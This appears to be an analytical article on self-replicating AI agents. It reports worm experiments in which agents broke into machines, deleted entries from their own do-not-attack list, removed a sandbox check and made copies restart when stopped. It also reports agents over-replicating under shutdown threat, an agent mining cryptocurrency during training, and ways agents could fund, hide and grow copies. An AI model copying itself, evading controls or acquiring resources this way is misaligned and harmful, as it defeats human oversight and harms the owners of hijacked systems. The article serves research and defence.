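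A personality self-replicator most closely resembles AgentWorm, which also spreads as text in an agent's instruction files. AgentWorm takes over agents that other people already run and pay for, whereas a personality self-replicator sets up new agents and has to find servers and money for them. An agent infected by AgentWorm is carrying the worm, while a personality self-replicator is closer to acting as one, although an investigator might find nearly identical files in both cases.

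### An outbreak under the wrong label

Suppose a freight company gives its staff AI assistants that read mail, keep notes and message one another. One morning, assistants in four offices start adding customer lists to their messages. The security team finds that the model wrote these messages without any employee asking for them. By noon, twice as many assistants are affected, and the team concludes that a rogue AI is copying itself through the company.

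The team therefore looks for an actor. It searches the servers for unauthorised copies of the model, blocks large file transfers and replaces the model with one from another developer. The search finds nothing, because no model has moved. When the new model starts work, it reads the old one's notes, which include a hostile text that arrived in a customer's email a week earlier, and the messages resume.

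Changing the model might slow the outbreak. In the trials by Zhang and colleagues, the rate was 84 per cent for the most susceptible model and 40 per cent for the least, but even at 40 per cent an assistant that exposes five others infects two of them on average. Deleting the customer's email would not be enough either because, as Matsuoka notes, that leaves whatever the agents have already stored in memory. The team has to disconnect the assistants from one another and remove the text from mailboxes, notes and instruction files before reconnecting them.

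If the messages had instead come from personality self-replicators that ran on rented servers and used stolen passwords to post as the company's assistants, cleaning the mailboxes would have left the agents running. The team would have needed to change the passwords and ask the model's provider to close the accounts the agents were using.

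## What have AI-driven worms done in experiments?

Researchers have worked up to AI-driven worms in stages, giving agents less help at each stage but always some. In the early experiments, an agent already had access to a second machine and only had to install a working copy of itself there. Later, agents had to break in first. In 2026 a team in Toronto released a worm into a network of 33 machines and let it run for a week.

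### Copying without breaking in

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported early successes at self-replication with two models in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 models, most of them from 2024. A trial counted as a success only if the copy ran separately from the original and answered a message. To succeed, an agent had to move its files, notice which software was missing, and start both the model and the harness.

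Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded seven times each. One of the eleven had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. Models with greater general ability tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of about 0.69.

The researchers told each agent to replicate and gave it the credentials for the target machine, so the task involved no hacking. It resembled what a system administrator does when setting up a second server.

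### Breaking in, then copying

In an experiment by Air and colleagues at Palisade, the agent started on one machine and also had to break into another, which ran a web application with a single, fairly easy flaw. The prompt named the target and the aim, but the agent had to find the flaw and decide how to use it. A run succeeded if a copied model on the second machine answered requests.

| Model | Success, excluding refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
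|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% (0 of 85) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |

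Palisade reports the rates in the middle column, which exclude runs where the model refused the task. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring ability, since an attacker can reword a request until the model accepts it. But once a worm is spreading by itself, nobody is there to reword the request, and a copy that refuses ends its branch of the outbreak. Refusals were also erratic. Qwen3.5-122B never refused in 114 runs as the second attacker in a chain, but refused in 327 of 421 runs as the third.

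The 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 would also apply only to a worm's first step. Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers, so an agent using them has no weights to copy. In these runs, the agent installed Qwen3.5-122B on the target instead, so every later step would depend on Qwen's skill. The Claude results still show how quickly the ability is improving, and they give some idea of what open-weight models may do when they catch up.

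To test whether a model could spread from machine to machine, Air and colleagues set up four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Each of the last three had a different security flaw. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine, and the model and its copies took over the other three in turn. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per takeover. The researchers then ended the test, with the last copy still working.

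One completed chain shows that a worm can get through every step, but not how often it would. In the team's separate tests with the larger Qwen model, excluding refusals, 19 per cent of runs succeeded at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. As a rough estimate, about one chain in a thousand would succeed with only one try at each step. A practical worm would need to retry or attack many machines at once.

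### A week on a network

The worm that Guan and colleagues built in Toronto could do both. They tested it on an isolated network that imitated a company's, with servers, workstations and small devices such as a printer and a camera. Every machine had at least one planted weakness. Some ran old software with a documented flaw, while others had administrative mistakes, such as a default password.

The worm started from a single machine, with no information about the others. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, without intervening. On average, the worm identified the planted weakness on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

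The 23.1 machines are 70 per cent of the network's 33 machines. Guan and colleagues describe them as 73.8 per cent of the network, and press reports have repeated that figure, but it is their share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified.

Only 44 per cent of exploitation attempts succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the agent had chosen a suitable attack but made a mistake in writing or running it. The worm made up for this by trying again, often from a different copy. If every attempt had an independent 44 per cent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82 per cent of the time. But the chances varied widely between machines. The worm compromised one web server in all 15 attempts, but succeeded in only one of 54 attempts against a server with the flaw behind the 2017 Equifax breach. Retrying therefore helped most against moderately difficult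 machines.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts (61 per cent), using public advisories that its harness retrieved during the attack. A single document was enough for two of the flaws. The network had no real internet connection, so the experiment shows that the worm can use new information once it has it, but not that it could find such information by itself. Human attackers were also quick to exploit one of the three flaws, doing so on real systems within ten hours of its disclosure.

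### Changes to its own code

The worm rewrote its own code several times, although the researchers had not asked it to. The code included a list of addresses that the worm must not attack. In some runs, the agent found the list and deleted its next target's address. Another part of the code checked at start-up that the worm was inside the laboratory's virtual machines. On two operating systems, this check failed by mistake, so new copies shut down. Several times, the agent that had launched the copy read the error message, found the check and removed it, and the next copy ran.

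In two other runs, the agent set a copy to restart automatically if somebody stopped it. Guan and colleagues had not instructed it to do this, and doing so did not count toward their measures of success.

None of this allowed the worm to escape, because the controls that confined it ran outside the machines it could reach. The researchers supplied the goal, but these episodes are still better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than the worm's spread, because the agent dealt with a faulty start-up check that nobody had foreseen. The episodes also suggest that a rule stored in an agent's own files is a weak safeguard, since the agent may treat it as a fault to repair.

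One run showed how hard such a worm could be to stop. The researchers had accidentally included the network's administrator passwords with the worm, and they left the run out of their results. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the team shut the agents down by hand but missed one. It still had the passwords, and copies of the worm filled the network again.

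### What the experiment left out

Guan and colleagues made the network easy to infect. Every machine was meant to be vulnerable, although a set-up error protected one in 10 of the 15 runs. No security software was running, and every machine could reach every other. On a real network, a worm would have to find the vulnerable machines among many that were not, while somebody might be watching. However, a criminal would presumably add the ways of hiding that the researchers left out.

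The researchers also wrote the tools that the worm used to copy itself. The model kept making errors when it tried to install its software without these tools. With them, it started a copy on 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over. The model still had to handle unusual cases, but much of the copying was done by ordinary code that people had written.

Another gap is that infected machines relied on a shared pool of models that the researchers operated. The team had 30 graphics processors for 15 simultaneous runs, too few to equip each simulated network separately. Requests travelled back along the chain of infection to the first machine, which passed them to the pool. Disconnecting that machine would have cut off every copy of the worm from the models, so these runs had a single point of failure, although Guan and colleagues argue that their design has none.

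A separate experiment tested whether the worm could install its own model. The agent started with administrator access to a machine that had a graphics processor, and it got a local model and a copy of the worm running in 22 of 32 attempts. Ordinary copying, without the local model, succeeded in 30 of the same 32 attempts. Each part of the worm worked, but no single run had all the parts working together across a network.

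### Slower than Code Red

In the Toronto runs, the worm took about five days to reach half of the network. In the epidemic equation that fitted Code Red, the ratio of infected to uninfected machines doubles at regular intervals. If one of 33 machines is infected at the start, that ratio is 1 to 32 and must double five times to reach 1 to 1. The implied doubling time is therefore about 24 hours, compared with 23 minutes for Code Red.

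However, the equation describes this worm badly. With a 24-hour doubling time, it predicts fewer than 7 infected machines after three days, then faster growth to about 26 by the end of the week. Guan and colleagues observed growth that was linear at first and then slowed, finishing at 20.4 copies. If the worm had spread at a steady pace and reached half of the network on day five, it would have infected 3.3 machines a day, or about ten after three days.

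Growth accelerates in the equation because each infected machine helps search for new ones. This didn't happen in Toronto, for several possible reasons. The worm tended to infect the easiest machines first, leaving harder ones for later copies. With only 33 machines, growth also had little room to build up. And the computing pool could handle only about ten requests at once from each run, so beyond a certain point an extra copy would mostly have lengthened the queue. The results don't show which reason mattered most.

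The answer would matter much more on a larger network. In a company with 10,000 equally vulnerable machines, a worm whose infections doubled daily would reach half of them in about 13 days. At a steady 3.3 machines a day, it would need more than four years. Neither figure is a forecast, but the gap between them shows that a 33-machine test reveals little about how fast a worm would spread through a large network.

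The third explanation, limited computing, would probably matter on real networks too. Any machine that Code Red infected could search for new targets as well as the first one, but an AI-driven worm gains planning capacity only from machines with a suitable graphics processor. On a hijacked printer, the worm can carry out an attack but needs a model running elsewhere to decide what to do. Even among the graphics processors in the Toronto pool, one type could handle only about three requests at a time.

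### What a copy has to carry

Slammer's single message took a fraction of a second to send, but transferring the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B would take about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. The receiving machine also needs the right software and enough graphics memory to hold the model. In the Palisade experiments, Qwen3.5-122B ran on two high-end data-centre processors. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which completed the four-machine chain, needed only one.

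Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have such processors, can be reached from the internet and are weak enough to break into. The Toronto design reduces this problem because most infected machines can use a model running on one of the few that host one. Guan and colleagues also estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre graphics processors in four years. But a processor in a distant data centre is of little use to a worm inside a hospital network unless the worm can break into that data centre or send requests to it.

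The slower pace gives defenders more time. With a 24-hour doubling time, they could shrink the outbreak if they cleaned machines within about 35 hours of infection on average, compared with 33 minutes for Code Red. Many organisations would still be too slow, and some might not notice the infection at all. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant that put the median time to detect an intrusion at 10 days. As with Mirai, defenders would also have to block the route the worm used to get in.

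### Would a model do this without instructions?

The agents in Toronto and at Palisade copied themselves because they were told to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves without being asked. They put 21 models in charge of an online service running on a cluster of machines and gave each model ten trials in each of two situations. In one, demand for the service rose and the agent had to restore normal performance. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available.

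Starting more copies was a legitimate response, so the researchers counted how often an agent started more than the task required. More than half of the models showed what they call a pronounced tendency to do so, the finding that Air and colleagues cite. The same model could behave very differently in the two situations. Claude Sonnet 4 never made excess copies when demand rose, but made them in 90 per cent of trials when the service was under threat. Qwen2.5-72B made them in every trial when demand rose and in none when the service was under threat.

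In this experiment, "replication" meant starting more copies of a service on a cluster that the agent already had permission to manage, and no agent broke into anything. The weights of the Claude and GPT models stayed on their developers' servers. An agent ordered to keep a service running has an obvious reason to start spare copies, even if it has no tendency to preserve itself. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that agents overuse resources under pressure, but weak evidence that they tend to preserve themselves.

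Zhang and colleagues also tested self-preservation directly. When they told the agents not to consume any cluster resources, OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in two trials out of ten, down from nine. When they added that an agent would be shut down and replaced if it failed, o4-mini replicated in three. They see a worrying tendency to ignore rules when survival is at stake, but a difference of one trial in ten could easily be chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating when given the rule, and adding the threat did not change that.

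These findings are compatible with the UK AI Security Institute's results up to 2025, in which models became better at copying themselves but did not try to do so spontaneously. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents tasks for which copying was useful, and many copied themselves too much. An agent that nobody has given a reason to copy itself may never try. For now, the more likely danger is an agent that someone instructs to spread, or one that copies itself to complete an assigned task. The second is harder to rule out because nobody can list in advance every task that copying would help with.

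### The sceptics' case

Several security specialists think these experiments sound more alarming than they are. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence describes the Palisade agent's work as "fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks". He adds that the most powerful models are currently far too large to replicate this way. Experts in the article also say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Watkins worries more about criminals who use agents to speed up familiar attacks.

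Trevor Horwitz of the security firm TrustNet makes a similar argument about the Toronto worm in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*. He says real company networks are "messy", with inconsistent settings, old systems and security tools that would all get in a worm's way. He expects attackers to use AI to improve particular parts of an attack before anyone releases a worm like this one. Security firms tend to gain from alarm, which makes his calm somewhat more persuasive.

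Air and colleagues accept that their targets were easy and lacked normal defences. On detection, they reply that large model transfers are routine for organisations that work with AI, and that their agents used several transfer methods. Some agents downloaded the model from a public website instead of copying it from the previous machine, so defenders watching only for transfers between their own machines would have missed the download. This reply is convincing for an AI company or a university laboratory, but in an accountant's office a 119-gigabyte download should still stand out if someone is monitoring the network.

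Guan and colleagues reply that the limits of their experiment apply to this worm, not to AI-driven worms in general. Their model was small and far from the best available, and most of its failures were coding errors, which better models should make less often. They also note that most real attacks rely on known flaws and poor configuration, as their worm did, so the messiness of real networks can help a worm as well as hinder it. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security, who also urges companies not to panic, tells TechTarget that large companies tend to have these weaknesses.

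The replies show that AI-driven worms are feasible and likely to improve, but leave open whether one could sustain itself on a defended network. Guan and colleagues say their core finding of a "self-sustaining process" holds regardless of the model's current limits. This claim goes beyond their evidence, because the worm never faced a defender and never ran entirely on computers it had taken over.

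### Why patching one flaw no longer ends the spread

Even with these reservations, the experiments show a clear difference from earlier worms. Only one of the 33 machines in the Toronto network had the flaw that WannaCry exploited, so WannaCry could have infected at most one machine there, and patching that machine would have stopped it completely. The AI-driven worm copied itself to about 20 machines, and the same patch would have removed only one of its potential targets.

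Defenders who take a conventional worm apart learn every attack it carries. A captured copy of the Toronto worm would reveal its model, its harness and a library of general guidance, but not a complete list of future attacks, because the agent composes many of them after it has seen the target. The worm did about as well against badly configured machines, for which no ready-made attack existed, as against software with documented flaws.

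Patching protects fewer machines against an agent that can exploit several weaknesses than against a worm that depends on one. Suppose each machine has five possible weaknesses, and defenders have repaired each one on 90 per cent of machines. The worm can attack the 10 per cent of machines where its weakness remains. The agent is blocked only on machines where defenders have repaired all five. If the repairs are independent, that is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of machines, which leaves 41 per cent open. The agent would not succeed against all of those, but it has about four times as many possible victims. Repairing the worm's weakness on every machine would stop the worm but leave 34 per cent of machines open to the agent.

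The agent can also use what it learns on one machine to enter another. Several machines in the Toronto network were accessible only with a password that the worm had to find elsewhere, and copies of the worm shared the passwords they found. Patching software doesn't stop a worm from using a stolen password. A worm that can read security advisories may also use newly published flaws to gain new ways in while defenders are still closing the old ones.

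The Toronto worm's ability to adapt had limits. It used only known weaknesses and well-understood kinds of mistakes. Its model tended to repeat failed attacks, so the researchers added rules to the harness that forced it to move on. The model's weights stayed the same, so later copies of the worm had better information than the first but were no more skilled.

The comparison with traditional worms is therefore most misleading about what happens after defenders repair a flaw. Besides repairing flaws, defenders need measures that work whichever attack comes next, such as dividing up the network and giving each machine its own password so that a stolen password is less useful. Defenders can also exploit the worm's need for computing power. On a network without a suitable graphics processor, every copy has to use a model outside the network, and blocking that connection would leave the copies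 in place but unable to plan their next attack.

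## Could an AI pay for its own computing the way botnets earn money?

An AI agent that copies itself can take over graphics processors, as the Toronto worm was designed to do, or it can rent them. Renting costs money every hour, so an agent that rents needs an income. Botnet operators have long made money from machines they do not own, and measurements of their earnings give a rough idea of how much computing an agent could afford.

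### What a hijacked machine earns

Spam is the best-documented way botnets earn money. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured the sales of a botnet called Storm. Storm's ordinary machines sent the emails, and other infected machines relayed orders to them from a few servers that the operators ran. The researchers ran eight of these relays by infecting machines of their own. They changed the links in some of the emails as the orders passed through, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' website. The copy recorded attempts to buy but took no card details.

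Over 26 days, the altered emails included almost 350 million advertisements for an online pharmacy. They led to 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.5 million emails. The purchases came to $2,731.88, an average of just under $100 each.

The researchers estimated that they had handled about 1.5 per cent of Storm's traffic, which implies that the whole botnet's pharmacy sales were about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. If the campaign had run without a break, it would have brought in about $3.5 million a year. An IBM security specialist had claimed that Storm's spam made "millions and millions of dollars every day". Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns, since 28 sales is a very small sample.

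The pharmacy probably took about half of this, leaving Storm's operators $1.75 million a year. Sending 350 million emails at the usual retail price would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times what the sales brought in. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspect that the operators were sending their own spam, and that their main cost was the equivalent of two or three good programmers.

Spamming also made the machines less useful by getting them blacklisted. Of the 40,864 that reported deliveries, 81 per cent appeared on a widely used blacklist at some point. Most were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and those added later were typically listed within an hour and a half.

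Operators can also sell access to the machines. *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues) studied services that install a customer's malware on computers that somebody else has already compromised. These services charged $7 to $180 per thousand installations, according to MIT Technology Review's *Most Malware Tied to ‘Pay-Per-Install’ Market* (2011). The price depends mostly on where the machines are. According to Computerworld's *US and UK zombies demand top dollar*, a thousand machines cost $110 to $180 in the United States and Britain, $20 to $60 in the rest of Europe, and less than $10 elsewhere.

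At those prices, an infected computer is worth between a fraction of a cent and 18 cents. The Storm sales of $2,731.88 across 40,864 machines fall within that range, at about 7 cents per machine, although the machines may have earned more through relays that the researchers did not control.

Caballero and colleagues explain that the market exists because few criminals can write malware, spread it, evade defenders and turn the result into money on their own, so they specialise and trade. An AI agent could do the same. If it was good at breaking into machines but bad at selling pills, it could sell access to the machines.

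Two other ways of earning money depend less on persuading the public. In click fraud, hijacked machines imitate people clicking on advertisements. The advertiser pays for each click, and the operator collects a share through the website that displayed the advertisement. In cryptojacking, the hijacked machine performs calculations that a cryptocurrency network rewards with coins, so the operator needs no customer. The machine's owner pays for the electricity.

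Criminals also steal credentials for cloud accounts and run AI models at the account holder's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. This would be the most direct method for an AI agent, because the agent would get computing without having to handle any money.

### How many processors would that rent?

Air and colleagues put the cost of renting an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, at $1 to $2 an hour. One A100 can run Qwen3.6-27B, the model that completed their four-machine chain. Dividing Storm's daily income by 24, and then by the hourly rent, gives the number of A100s that income would pay for around the clock.

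| Storm's income from pharmacy spam | Per hour | A100s at $2 an hour | A100s at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sales, average day ($7,000) | $292 | 146 | 292 |
| After the pharmacy's half ($3,500) | $146 | 73 | 146 |
| All sales, active day ($9,500) | $396 | 198 | 396 |
| After the pharmacy's half ($4,750) | $198 | 99 | 198 |

On an average day, Storm's operators could have paid for 73 to 146 copies of the smaller model. The larger Qwen3.5-122B needs two processors of a more powerful type, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour, so the same money would pay for only 18 to 29 copies.

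This compares income from 2008 with rents from 2026, and it leaves out every cost except the pharmacy's share. It also assumes that the agent already has a botnet, because the rented processors would only do the planning and tens of thousands of other machines would still have to send the spam. At Storm's rates, it takes 6 to 12 million emails to pay for one A100 for a day.

Spam pays poorly, however, and an agent needs little money. Renting an A100 costs $24 to $48 a day, while eight hours of work at the US federal minimum wage pays $58. An agent that could keep even a badly paid remote job would earn enough to pay for its computing, and a single ransom of $100,000 would keep one copy running for between 6 and 11 years. Whether an AI could support itself therefore depends less on the price of computing than on whether it can do anything, legal or not, that people reliably pay for.

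### Could hijacked home computers run the model?

An agent with a botnet could avoid rent by running its model on the hijacked machines if they were powerful enough, but most home computers are not. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces that to about 14 gigabytes, plus some working memory, but makes the model less accurate. The compressed model would fit on the best gaming graphics cards, which have 32 gigabytes, but not in the graphics memory of an ordinary laptop.

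Air and colleagues point out that the two smaller models in their experiments are small enough to run on a top consumer graphics card. They ran the experiments on data-centre processors, so it is uncertain how well a compressed copy would break into other machines.

Machines with such cards could still be cheaper than renting. Suppose one infected computer in 200 has a suitable card. At $180 per thousand machines, the agent would pay $36 for each usable card, about the same as a day's rent for an A100. Any card that lasted longer than a couple of days would cost less than renting. But the price is from 2011, and the one-in-200 figure is a guess. The cards are also slower than an A100, and the computers' owners switch them off at night and may notice if games stutter.

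A larger model would have to be split between several homes. Qwen3.5-122B takes up 119 gigabytes, so it would need at least four or five such cards. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece would have to pass through all the machines in turn. If five machines each added a delay of 50 milliseconds, the model would produce four pieces a second. An agent can easily write 10,000 pieces during a task, which would take over 40 minutes. The machines could work on several tasks at once, but each task would be just as slow, and all of them would stop whenever one of the machines was turned off or put to sleep.

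Hijacked home computers are therefore more useful to an AI for the jobs they already do, such as sending spam and disguising where traffic comes from. The model would run elsewhere and control them, taking the place of the botnet's operator.

### Profit that stays inside the system

To spend the profit, a botnet operator has to get it out of the botnet, which is often the riskiest part of the business. The operator has to turn stolen funds or cryptocurrency into ordinary money and disguise its source, usually with the help of people who move it through their own bank accounts. Investigators who cannot find the machines may still trace the payments to a person.

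An AI agent whose only goal was to keep running would have much less money to launder than a botnet operator. Some computing marketplaces accept cryptocurrency, and developers have built payment systems that let software agents buy computing with it. Such an agent could spend the cryptocurrency it earned on computing without opening a bank account. Investigators could still trace the payments, but they would find a rented server rather than property that a person had bought.

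Botnets already reinvest in their own growth. Storm used some of its capacity to send emails that infected more computers, and Kanich and colleagues estimate that these campaigns could add 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day. But new machines don't give a botnet more operators. Storm still depended on the same few programmers to write its software and respond to defenders. When an AI agent rents another processor, it gains another worker that can plan, write code and look for customers.

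An agent that can steal processors has even less use for money. It would gain little by mining cryptocurrency on stolen processors and spending the coins to rent others. If an hour of mining earned more than an hour's rent, the people who rent out processors would mine on them instead. So an hour of mining will usually buy less than an hour of computing, and the agent would do better to run a copy of itself on the stolen processor. Mining would be worthwhile only if the machine could not run the model, the agent expected to lose the machine soon, or it needed money for something else.

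### How income could turn into growth

The threat that METR calls rogue replication depends on this kind of reinvestment. An agent has to get through four steps:

- it starts to run outside anyone's control, because somebody releases it deliberately, loses control of it or fails to stop it from copying out its weights;
- it earns more than its computing costs;
- it turns the surplus into more computing and starts copies there;
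- the copies survive long enough to do the same.

A simple formula connects the last three. Suppose that each copy earns *r* dollars a day and costs *c* dollars a day to run. Starting a new copy costs *F* dollars, for such things as a deposit and a stolen identity, and defenders stop each copy after *L* days on average. Over its life, each copy then pays for this many new ones:

*R* = (*r* − *c*) · *L* / *F*

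As with a worm, the population grows only if *R* is above one. Suppose an agent pays $48 a day for an A100, earns $60 a day, and needs $120 to start a new copy. If copies last 30 days, each can pay for three more. If they last 8 days, each can pay for only 0.8 on average, so the population shrinks even though every copy makes a daily profit.

Small changes in earnings have a large effect on growth because only the surplus pays for new copies. If the same agent earned $120 a day instead of $60, its surplus would rise from $12 to $72. A copy that lasted 8 days would then pay for almost five others. An improvement in the model could therefore turn a shrinking population into a fast-growing one, with little warning from its earlier performance.

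Growth would slow as the copies began to compete for the same victims and customers. If they earned money only from pharmacy spam, they would share a fixed number of buyers, so *r* would fall as the number of copies rose. Once each copy earned only enough to cover its rent, there would be nothing left to reinvest. The table above gives the size at which this would happen for a population with Storm's income. At $2 an hour, that income could support at most 146 copies of the smaller model, even if the population kept all the sales revenue. To grow further, the agents would have to find other ways to earn money.

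If an agent steals its computing, *c* falls to almost nothing, and the limit becomes the number of processors it can reach and break into.

### What stands in the way

Large cloud providers check their customers' identities. Air and colleagues cite RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests that divides self-replication into separate skills, including obtaining resources and staying in operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families. The models tested could do much of the technical work of renting a server, but they failed at identity checks. An agent may also get fewer than ten tries in practice, because a provider that catches one forged document can block the account.

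Later models may be better at forging documents, and there are other ways around the checks. An agent could use a stolen account, whose real owner has already passed them, until the owner noticed the bill. It could rent from marketplaces that accept cryptocurrency, which check customers less strictly but have far fewer processors. It could also pay someone to open an account, or trick them into it. North Korean operatives who used AI tools to get remote jobs at American companies still needed people in the United States to receive and look after their laptops.

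An agent could ask for money openly. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that its creator ran partly as performance art, received $50,000 from the investor Marc Andreessen. It became a millionaire on paper after an anonymous supporter gave it some of a new cryptocurrency, which it then promoted. Much of this success came from its novelty, so a thousand copies of it would probably not have done as well.

An AI agent that turned to crime would compete with people who can use the same models. If AI makes fraud cheaper, human gangs will commit more of it, victims will become more suspicious and each attempt will earn less. Gangs also have bank accounts and contacts that an agent lacks. But the agent pays no wages. Kanich and colleagues thought Storm's profit margins might be thin enough for new defences to make spamming unprofitable, and much of its cost was skilled labour. An agent that needs only $24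 to $48 a day could keep running on earnings too small to attract a programmer.

Reliability may be the hardest problem for now. An agent that supports itself has to keep its accounts open, pay its bills and avoid scams for weeks, with nobody to fix its mistakes. If it has a 5 per cent chance each day of making an error that ends the business, only about 21 per cent of copies will last 30 days. In the formula above, such errors shorten *L* just as shutdowns do. But this obstacle is shrinking. Air and colleagues cite a METR estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months.

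Leading developers have nevertheless reduced the weight they give autonomous replication in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

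One can reasonably argue that this threat deserves a lower priority, because the amounts of computing involved would be small for a long time. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped at least 15 million processors in four years, and even 292 processors would be only about one in 50,000 of that total. Renting 1 per cent of the 15 million would cost at least $1.3 billion a year, more than 370 times Storm's annual sales. A population of agents that earned only enough to pay for its own computing would be a nuisance on the scale of existing cybercrime. To do much greater damage, it would need abilities that would be dangerous even in an AI that had never copied itself.

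The case is weaker if the agents can steal computing on a large scale, because rent would no longer limit them. It also assumes that defenders would use the time slow growth gives them.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

In December 2025, a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba described an AI agent that had apparently tried to acquire resources without being instructed to. *Let It Flow* (2025) is mainly a technical account of how the team built the agent, ROME, for programming and other multi-step tasks. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. ROME practised in sandboxes meant to limit what it could reach.

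Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with the training records, the suspicious traffic consistently matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team also found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic.

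In one incident the team describes, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, of a type that could let somebody through the firewall. In another, it used graphics processors assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency. None of the tasks asked for or required either action. The team concluded that the behaviour arose as "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools freely under reinforcement learning. They then created training examples in which an agent has similar opportunities but acts safely.

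The phrase "instrumental side effects" combines two explanations, because an instrumental action serves a further aim and a side effect does not. If the mining was instrumental, the agent should have had a use for the coins, such as renting its own computing, but the team reports no attempt to spend them. The team also does not report the sum mined, the number of episodes or who owned the wallet that received the coins.

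Reward doesn't obviously explain the mining either. Mining does nothing to make a program pass its tests, and it might even slow the agent by taking processors away from the work. Training can encourage agents to break rules, but it does so when breaking them improves the score. 80,000 Hours quotes METR's finding of this kind of behavior, that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks".

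The agent may have been repeating something it had learned. ROME's training material included large amounts of code and records of people working at the command line, and instructions for setting up mining software are common online. A model trying out many different actions might occasionally follow such instructions even if it had no use for the money. This would fit the irregular timing, but nothing in the team's account confirms it.

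The logs also don't fully rule out an outside attacker. The team built its practice tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories. If one of these contained a hidden mining program, the agent could have started it by installing what looked like ordinary software, and the logs would still show the agent giving the command. The outside connection leaves the same possibility open, because the team says the agent established and used it but does not identify who ran the machine at the other end. The team's statement that the agent acted "proactively" is evidence against an outside attacker, but the team does not publish the commands.

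The wallet would be the most useful evidence. If its address came from a file in a practice task, the agent was probably carrying out somebody else's scheme. If the agent created the wallet itself, kept the keys and returned to it in later episodes, it would be much more plausible that the agent was gathering resources for a purpose. An address copied from an online tutorial would suggest imitation, and the coins would go to whoever wrote the tutorial.

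## Would the methods that shut down botnets stop self-copying AI agents?

A population of self-copying agents can grow only if its copies survive long enough to rent or break into more machines. How long they survive depends on what defenders can do, and the closest precedent for stopping them is the shutdown of botnets. In two of the largest cases, Conficker and Gameover Zeus, defenders cut infected machines off from their operators' commands without cleaning most of the machines or arresting the person in charge.

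### How operators control a botnet

In the simplest kind of botnet, all orders come from a central server. This is easy to run, but it gives defenders a single target. If they seize the server or get the hosting company to disconnect it, the orders stop. Operators therefore often have infected machines find the server through a domain name, which can be pointed to a new location if the server moves. Defenders then have to take control of the name as well.

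Cutting off orders works only as long as defenders can keep it up. In late 2008, authorities took down the servers that controlled Srizbi, a large spam botnet. The security firm FireEye then registered the domain names that the infected machines would try next, so that the operators couldn't. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, FireEye could not fund this for much longer than two weeks. The operators regained control because the machines were still infected.

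In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected machines pass orders to one another. Virus Bulletin's *Game over for GameOver Zeus botnet?* (2014) explains that this keeps the operator's infrastructure hidden and makes a takedown much harder. With no central server to seize, defenders have to interfere with the connections between machines. But each machine has to know how to reach some of the others, so investigators who examine one can find its neighbours.

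### Conficker

Conficker was a worm that built a botnet. It appeared in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. In January 2009, the security firm Qualys estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

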